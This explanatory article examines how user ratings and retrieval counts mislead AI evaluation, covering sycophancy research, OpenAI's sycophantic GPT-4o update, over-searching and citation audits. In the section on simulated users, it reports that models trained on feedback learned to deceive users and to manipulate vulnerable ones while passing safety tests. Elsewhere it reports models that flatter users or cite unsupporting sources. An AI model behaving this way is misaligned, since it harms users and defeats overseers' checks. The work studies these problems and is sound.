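To estimate this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The answers that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.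 These reward models therefore usually favoured correction, but on a large minority of questions they would train a model to repeat the user's error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that the company had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

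In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI gave neither the weights nor the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

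In the review that followed, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

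The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they measured thumbs ratings, which the developers had just used to train the model. A model trained to earn approval should get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

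In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it approves launches:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a proxy measure or testers' opinions and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
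- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Under the first promise, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The promise sets no threshold for how strong such doubts must be, so a manager with good A/B results and a few uneasy colleagues would still have to use judgement.

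### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report from November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the version OpenAI released was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had said that it examined usage patterns in such tests, but not that they had favoured this model. If the employees are right, the return rate wrongly favoured HH, as the ratings did.

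The two accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the launch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion stayed outside the formal review. The newspaper also reports a simpler explanation than OpenAI's, which is that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

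OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the current version, so several updates in a row can each add a little flattery and still pass.

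### Training on simulated users

OpenAI caught its problem within days because the flattery was obvious to many people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training on ratings could also produce harm that most users would never see. The study used simulated users because exposing real people to such models would have been costly and possibly unethical.

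They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers then trained the chat model on especially good and bad ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They designed four settings in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

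| Setting | Why a bad answer earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | The user wants support for a harmful urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | The user cannot see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user enjoys the choice at first and rates later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
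| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The researchers had at first assumed that every user would reward it, which is unrealistic for personal problems because many people would prefer honest advice. They therefore made only some users in that setting "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

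Harm this selective is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations involve gameable users, a reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the harm, as the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a stronger language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely confirming bookings and instead subtly discouraged users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New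 York in such weather, which the filter was worse at recognising as harmful.

The experiment shows what can happen in training if some users are gameable, but it doesn't show how common such users are. The researchers chose the settings because they expected problems in them, and they acknowledge that the setting on risky choices is unrealistic. The descriptions of gameable users also stated that they were gullible or dependent, although the results held when the researchers removed this hint. They found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, all now old.

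Their explanation of why user ratings are riskier than annotators' votes does not depend on the simulation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Users reveal much about themselves as they talk, and an assistant with a memory has even more information about them.

### Experiments on people who receive flattering advice

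*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people. The researchers first measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one test case, in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

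Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic adviser. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

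| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An operator that looked only at the last two rows would choose the sycophantic adviser. Participants also trusted it more, and many described it as objective or fair. Neither making its tone less warm nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effects on judgement. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

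The experiments had no neutral adviser, since participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. This matters most in the live chat, where nobody had established who was in the wrong and some people who felt more certain may have been justified. The imagined disputes are better evidence of misjudgement because participants' views could be compared with an outside verdict, though that verdict came from Reddit users with their own norms. Participants reported their ratings and intentions straight after the advice, so these do not show what they would have thought of it once the dispute was over.

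### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of votes to see whether people reliably prefer flattery. An automated grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

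| Collection | Who voted | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Voters preferred agreement only modestly overall, and much of that preference is harmless because they often favoured agreement when the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Like people who press thumbs-up, they were ordinary users choosing the answer they personally liked. Their votes fit the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, though Chatbot Arena differs from the other collections in many other ways.

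Sycophancy can also arise before a model is trained on preference votes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Models that had learned from example answers, but not yet from preferences, already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later rise, of nearly 12 points, came in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

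These results weaken the claim that ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but they do not rule out ratings as a cause in OpenAI's case. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters may respond differently from GPT-4o, and OpenAI had added ratings from live users to a model that was already somewhat sycophantic.

Replacing human raters with a language model may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small model on the scores. The small model showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement when the criteria emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

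### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent models still show the problem, but studies measure it on different scales, so trends are hard to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Conversation history also raised it, even when the history belonged to a different person. These results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory, and the effect occurs without any further training.

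Developers now measure sycophancy themselves. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations, and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Both scores are low, but they come from the company's own test, and Williams and colleagues showed that a general test can miss behaviour aimed at a few users.

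OpenAI has also changed its training rewards. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, cites the company's GPT-5 documentation, which describes a reward meant to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derive a simple version of such a reward, which subtracts a fixed amount whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This method needs a reliable way to detect such answers, and a model under enough training pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. An operator can also lose goodwill when its model flatters users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

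### What ratings catch

Despite these problems, an operator that stopped collecting ratings would lose a good source of warnings. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after its release, when it discovered problems that its offline evaluations had missed. Users run into faults that nobody thought to cover in a fixed set of test questions.

Ratings can reveal rare faults even when few people rate answers. Suppose an assistant normally gets 1,000 thumbs-down in a million answers, and chance typically moves that count by about 32. If an update garbles 1% of answers and one in twenty of the people affected presses thumbs-down, the count rises by 500. The operator would notice at once, whereas a reviewer who read 50 random answers would miss the fault about 60% of the time.

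Ratings also help predict users' later behaviour. In Meta's data, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of thumbs-down on a user's first day was associated with 7% lower odds that the user was still active in the second week, while the same rise in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds. These are correlations, and retention is itself a flawed measure of user goals. The classifier trained on hearts also predicted the change in hearts in A/B tests well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with that change across ten versions of the model that Meta had not optimised for hearts.

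Ratings are most useful where users can recognise a failure, such as code that crashes, a reply in the wrong language or an ignored instruction, and least useful where a wrong answer is pleasant and hard to check. An operator should therefore check accuracy before treating a rise in thumbs-up ratings as evidence that a new model is better. For hearts, Han and colleagues similarly recommend using the predicted score to stop a release that users will like less, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mainly measures positive tone.

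## Searches, retrieved documents and citations

*Retrieval volume* is the number of searches an assistant runs, documents it places in the model's input and sources it cites. The traveller's log lists four searches and seven sources. Ratings and return visits depend on what users do, but an assistant runs its own searches and adds its own citations, so an operator can raise the retrieval counts by changing a setting, whether or not users benefit.

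### The counts at each stage

Most assistants that search use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means fetching documents and adding them to the language model's input before it answers. *Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's two main parts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever commonly converts the question and each stored document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. The language model then answers using the question and the top-ranked documents.

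*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the retrieval system behind a public site of the same name, where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific papers. A language model first turns the user's question into search queries. The system fetches up to 40 passages from full papers and 20 abstracts, another model reranks them, and the top 30 go into the input. The model that writes the answer then selects which of the 30 to cite. A single question could therefore count as 60 documents fetched, 30 documents in the input and perhaps six sources cited.

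| Count | What an operator might take it to show | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Search calls | Thorough research | Earlier searches that failed, or a question that no search can answer |
| Documents fetched | Wide coverage | A vague query that matches many pages |
| Documents placed in the input | A well-informed answer | A generous limit on how many to pass on |
| Sources cited | A well-supported answer | Citations that do not support the claims beside them |
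| Retrievals of one stored item | A useful item | Wording that resembles many different questions |

Search counts have the same problem as message counts, which rise when answers fail. If a broken search index cut the chance of each search finding the traveller's rule from 80% to 25%, an assistant that kept searching until it found the rule would run four searches on average instead of 1.25, and would appear more thorough.

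The last count in the table is how often a stored item is retrieved across many conversations. A company whose assistant answers from its own help pages might use this count to decide which pages to keep. But a general page about changing a booking could be retrieved for hundreds of questions and answer none of them, while a page on refunds for one type of ticket might be retrieved twice a year and answer the question both times. None of the studies discussed below tests whether an item's retrieval count predicts how much it helps users, so they provide no evidence for using the count this way.

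### Searching for answers that do not exist

*Over-searching* means continuing to search when it no longer improves the response. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, measured it with 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of these were about the unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rested on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Still others left out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. The right response to such questions is *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by pointing out the problem or asking what the user meant.

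Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correct response | 382 | 765 |

The paper describes the first two changes as a 24.0% rise and a 12.8% fall. These are relative changes (13.3/55.5 and 7.0/54.7), equivalent to a rise of 13.3 percentage points and a fall of 7.0.

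Abstention got worse in most of the nine models, but usually only slightly. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall, since its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. The printed average of 54.7% seems too high, because the nine models' individual figures average 53.6%.

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the averages imply that search still raises total accuracy unless about two-thirds or more of users' questions are unanswerable. A share that high would be surprising, though the study does not show how common such questions are in practice, because Xie and colleagues took theirs from existing test sets. An operator might reasonably count a confident false answer as worse than a failure to answer, which would lower the threshold.

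Search may make abstention harder because people mostly write about what they know, and few pages explain that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was unanswerable. The six models examined abstained at least 89% of the time when all the evidence retrieved for a question gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. The questions in these two groups differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers added synthetic documents with signs of unanswerability to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the retriever ranked them too low.

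*Tokens per correctness*, the measure in the table's last row, divides the total cost of a set of responses by the number that were correct. An abstention counts as correct if the question was unanswerable. For a response in which the model writes *g* tokens, reads *x* tokens and runs *s* searches,

cost = *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*

The coefficients represent prices. Reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, and a search costs as much as writing 500 tokens.

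Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions, and for each one it reads 100 tokens and writes 200. If an input token counts as a quarter of an output token, each response costs 200 + 25 = 225. If 55 are correct, the cost per correct response is 22,500/55, or about 409. Now suppose the assistant runs one search per question, which adds 1,000 input tokens and a search charge equal to 500 output tokens. Each response then costs 200 + 275 + 500 = 975. If 58 are correct, the cost per correct response is 97,500/58, or about 1,681. This average doesn't show that the three additional correct responses cost 25,000 each. If the assistant could get the same 58 right by searching for only half the questions, the cost per correct response would fall to about 1,034.

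The figure of 500 tokens per search appears to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. If each search is counted at that rate, the assistant that searched every time would use about 15,200 tokens per correct response. The published results therefore probably understate how much search adds to the cost.

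Even so, the measure is more informative than a count of searches, because extra searching improves the score only if it produces enough additional correct responses. The measure includes the cost of computing but not the harm to a user who acts on a wrong answer. If the traveller's question was answerable, an assistant that wrongly tells her she has no claim gets the same score as one that says it cannot tell.

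The study also found that many searches were unnecessary. The researchers took questions that six models had answered correctly and cut each series of searches short to find the fewest that would have been enough. The models had run an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. In a separate test, allowing o4-mini one search raised its overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.9%, and allowing three raised it to 60.9%, but accuracy was 60.1% with a limit of 19.

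Poor search results also made models search more. When the researchers replaced up-to-date Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the average cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times what it had been, and answer accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.1%. They attribute the higher cost to additional searches, though longer documents would also have increased it.

Reducing unnecessary searches can be fairly simple. When researchers told six models that abstaining was acceptable, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. An operator with a target for search volume might still reject this change, because an assistant searches less when it recognises that a question is unanswerable.

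### When more documents help

Adding documents to the model's input gives it more chances to find the answer, but also more material to confuse it. The results of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on which effect is larger.

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) used questions that require several facts. For example, to give the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, a model must work out that the games were in St. Louis, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and what Missouri's summers are like. Each question came with 20 paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles, two to four of which contained the necessary facts. The researchers removed some of the unnecessary paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles. This kept the total length constant and the necessary facts in similar positions, so only the number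 of documents changed.

Most of the models did worse when given more documents. Levy and colleagues report losses of up to 20% in the published abstract, but reported losses of up to 10% in an earlier version of the paper. Qwen2 was an exception, with similar results however many documents it received.

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages that a retriever ranked highest for each of 1,500 questions, letting the total length grow with the number of passages. Most models generally became more accurate with more passages. The researchers advise that developers can keep adding passages up to the model's limit if the budget allows.

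The studies' designs explain much of the difference. Levy and colleagues always included the necessary facts, so additional documents could only make the task harder. Cao and colleagues used whatever the retriever returned, so additional passages could supply an answer missing from the first five. Suppose five passages contain the answer 60% of the time, and the model finds it in 90% of those cases and never succeeds otherwise. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If 50 passages contain the answer 80% of the time but the model finds it in only 80% of those cases, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Overall accuracy rises, as in the second study, even though the model is worse at using the passages, as in the first. If the answer had been present every time, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 80%.

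A rising average can also hide losses on particular questions. Cao and colleagues found that models given more passages kept getting some questions wrong that they had answered correctly with fewer. Retrieval itself can also cause such losses. Mistral Large, one of the models tested, did worse with retrieval than without it on about 14% of questions, and also did worse overall. An operator may accept some losses if the average improves, but can't tell from the number of documents in the input which users got worse answers.

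The kind of document matters as well as the number. Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2, a much older model, on documents that resemble the answer without containing it. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for example, such a document might describe his wife's horse. Accuracy was 56.4% when the model received only the document with the answer. Adding one distracting document caused most of the drop, lowering accuracy to 42.8%, and with 18 it fell to 37.8%.

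Random Wikipedia pages sometimes raised accuracy in that study, and the larger models tested by Levy and colleagues also improved as the number of random documents grew. This is weak evidence for adding random pages to today's assistants, but it suggests that documents related to the question that don't answer it are more harmful than obviously irrelevant ones. A retriever selects for similarity, so when it fails, it tends to return these related documents. For example, another airline's refund policy is more likely to mislead the traveller's assistant than an article about bees is.

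### How citations affect votes

Users can see citations but usually not the documents behind the rest of the answer. On Search Arena, part of the Chatbot Arena site, people compare assistants that search the web. For their paper *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on the site between March and May 2025, from users in 136 countries. Each user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the better one.

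The researchers then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with one more unit of a feature scores higher by that feature's coefficient, so a coefficient of 0 means the feature does not affect the prediction. The table compares the results with those from SciArena.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
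|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, an answer with a one-unit lead in number of citations has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 50% for an even match. The chance is 57.1% for the same lead in supporting citations and 56.8% for the same lead in irrelevant ones. A unit is a rescaled difference between the two answers, so these figures do not show the effect of adding one citation.

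People favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as supporting ones. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages only loosely connected with the claim, and in other cases the model had drawn a conclusion that went slightly beyond its source. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters may have taken the links as a sign of quality without opening them, though the study did not record whether they opened them.

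Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Answers with more citations may also be more thorough or clearer, and people may have voted for those qualities. To isolate the effect of citations, an experiment would need to show different people the same answer with different numbers of citations. The results for supporting and irrelevant citations are less certain than the others because they come from only about 800 conversations and a language model labelled each citation.

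The citation count is an imperfect predictor even of votes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally won more often in Search Arena, but they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. In their recorded reasoning, some of them discarded irrelevant pages. An operator that ranked models by citations per answer could therefore pick one that users like less.

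People did not always prefer answers from a model that could search. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on the general Chatbot Arena site, hiding citations so that they would not influence the votes. In 544 comparisons, 143 votes favoured the version with search, 156 favoured the one without, and the rest were ties. People preferred search when they wanted to look up a fact. They leaned towards the version without it for tasks such as editing a text, though that difference could be due to chance. A target for searches per conversation would encourage searching in both cases.

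SciArena's voters responded differently to poor citations. Zhao and colleagues collected over 20,000 votes from researchers. The first 102 researchers had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. The number of citations in an answer hardly affected the votes. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning, and irrelevant or contradicting ones lowered it by about the same amount. An answer with a one-unit lead in these poor citations had a 46% chance of winning.

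Expertise may explain the difference, since a researcher may know what a cited paper found without opening it. But other differences between the two sites could also matter. In SciArena, both models work from the same 30 documents and answer in plain text, whereas in Search Arena the models search for themselves. SciArena also puts irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so researchers might have been reacting mainly to the contradictions. The two studies also used different models to label the citations. Together, the studies suggest that votes can reward good citation in some settings, but most people who ask about airline refunds are more like Search Arena's voters. An operator that trains on their votes risks teaching its assistant to add links whether or not those links support anything.

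### Audits of citation support

A *deep-research* product runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini, and the ordinary search modes of all but Gemini. It collected the answers through the products' public websites, as a user would see them.

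Their method breaks an answer into statements and builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first table records which sources each statement cites, and the second records which sources support it. Comparing them reveals problems that a count would miss. For example, if the traveller's answer cites an airline's home page for a refund deadline that appears only in a government guide, the first table has a mark under the home page and the second has one under the guide. The citation is wrong even though the deadline is right and a source for it is on the list.

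Citation accuracy in the deep-research modes ranged from 40% to 80%. Many statements had no support in any source the product listed, including 74.6% of those from You.com's deep-research mode and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. Some products also listed many links they never cited, which can make an answer look better checked than it was. Counting every link as a source would reward products for listing uncited links.

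The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model judged about 80,000 pairs of statements and sources, and its judgements correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of people on a sample of 100. The researchers could not retrieve about 15% of the pages, so statements supported only by those pages may have counted as unsupported. The products have also changed since 2025. But the errors in judgement would have to be very large for the true results to be good.

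*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models in its own research agent, so its results describe models rather than finished products. For each citation, it tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's specific facts. The table shows four of the models.

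| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The differences between these models appear only when someone compares the claim with the text of the cited page. A reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the headlines would find little wrong with any of them. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest support of the four and produced the most citations of all the models tested.

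The researchers then varied the limit on how many times two models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports an average drop of 42%, meaning percentage points. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout.

A report that cites more sources can therefore contain more good citations and still be less reliable. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 citations at the lowest limit and 100 at the highest. About 8 of the 10 would support their claims, compared with about 17 of the 100. The number of good citations would roughly double, but the number of bad ones would rise from about 2 to 83, so a reader who checked one of the 100 at random would probably find a bad one.

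Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too much to read. The way they matched claims to citations may also have contributed, because they applied each citation to any uncited sentences just before it. Longer reports might contain more sentences that the model never meant to attribute to the cited source. The third test, which the paper calls factual accuracy, measures whether the source supports a claim, so a true claim fails if its source does not mention it. An experiment on two models also cannot show how others would respond, especially as these two differed so much.

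Published citation scores vary widely between audits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so a product that scores 78% in one audit is not necessarily better than one that scores 65% in another. The paper also distinguishes citations to nonexistent sources from citations to real sources that do not support the claim. Software can find many of the nonexistent sources by checking links, but finding unsupported claims requires reading the source.

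### Measuring support instead of volume

An operator can check whether the documents in the input together contain enough information to answer the question, which researchers call *sufficient context*. One document that gives the rule for the traveller's ticket may be enough, even when 30 documents without that rule would not be. Checking both the context and the answer also shows which part of the system failed.

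| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | The system worked as intended | The model misread or ignored the documents |
| Insufficient context | The model knew the answer already or guessed well | The search failed, and the model should have searched again or abstained |

These cases need different remedies, but you can't tell them apart from a count of documents. Better search would help in the bottom row, for instance, but if the model has misread the documents it already has, adding more could make things worse.

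Cao and colleagues used a rough version of this test to assess their retrievers, checking whether the retrieved text contained the known answer word for word. This check is easy to run, but a match can be misleading because a page may contain the word "Missouri" without the fact that St. Louis is there. The check also requires the correct answer in advance, which an operator rarely has for a live conversation. A reviewer or a language model can instead read the question and the documents and judge whether the documents are enough to answer it.

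Citations can be checked claim by claim for support. *Citation recall* measures the share of claims needing a source that have one supporting them, and *citation precision* measures the share of citations that are good. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) contains instructions for a language model to judge both. The model first decides whether a sentence needs a citation. Numbers, comparisons and concrete factual claims need one, but introductory phrases do not. A sentence that needs a citation and lacks one scores zero for recall.

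Suppose two answers to the traveller each make five claims that need a source.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited | 7 | 2 |
| Citations in the text | 8 | 5 |
| Citations that support their claim | 2 | 5 |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Citation precision | 25% | 100% |
| Citation recall | 40% | 100% |

Answer A scores higher on retrieval volume, and answer B scores higher on both measures of support. Recall and precision work best together, because each is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. An assistant could raise its precision by citing a source only for the one claim it is sure of, or its recall by attaching every source it found to every claim.

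The result also depends on how strict the judge is. For precision, *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a passage that supports some key points of the statement and rejects one that is almost unrelated to it. This standard is closer to the second of Onweller and colleagues' tests than to their third, and many models' scores on those two tests differed by over 30 points. A passage that confirms the airline's name and that a refund scheme exists, but gives a different deadline, might pass the lenient standard even though the traveller needs to get the deadline right.

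*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should make such checks possible when they design a research agent. A log of its searches and page visits records what it did, but often not which source supports each claim or how. The paper proposes that every key claim should link to specific evidence, that the agent should show contradictions between sources instead of obscuring them, and that checking should be easy enough to do at scale. The paper does not test whether users would check more, but a link to the exact sentence would at least let the traveller verify a deadline without reading a page of conditions.

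Claim-level support is still a proxy. A claim can match its source even when the source is outdated or wrong. An operator that rewards support too strongly may also get an assistant that makes only easily supported claims. "Refund rules vary between airlines" would pass every test in this section but not tell the traveller whether to file a claim.

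## How to measure whether the user got what they came for

Even a fully sourced answer may leave the traveller without her refund. To find out whether she reached her goal, the operator can ask her, infer it from what she writes next, have a language model grade the conversation, or check whether the airline issued the refund.

### Asking the user

The operator can choose users at random and ask them, at the end of a conversation, whether it solved their problem. Unlike a thumbs-up, the reply is about the user's purpose, and random selection avoids relying on people who feel strongly enough to press a button. Users can also report things the log doesn't show. A traveller might say, for example, that she only wanted to know whether a claim was worth the paperwork. The main drawback is that the question interrupts the user.

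Most users who are asked whether they got what they came for will ignore the question, and those who reply may differ from the rest. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users succeeded, and 2% of those who succeeded and 4% of those who failed reply. The operator receives 160 reports of success and 80 of failure, and concludes that 67% of users succeeded rather than 80%. If a new version raises the true figure to 85%, the survey figure rises to 74%. Both survey figures are too low, but they still rank the versions correctly, provided the new version doesn't change who replies or how well people can tell that they failed, as a more flattering version could.

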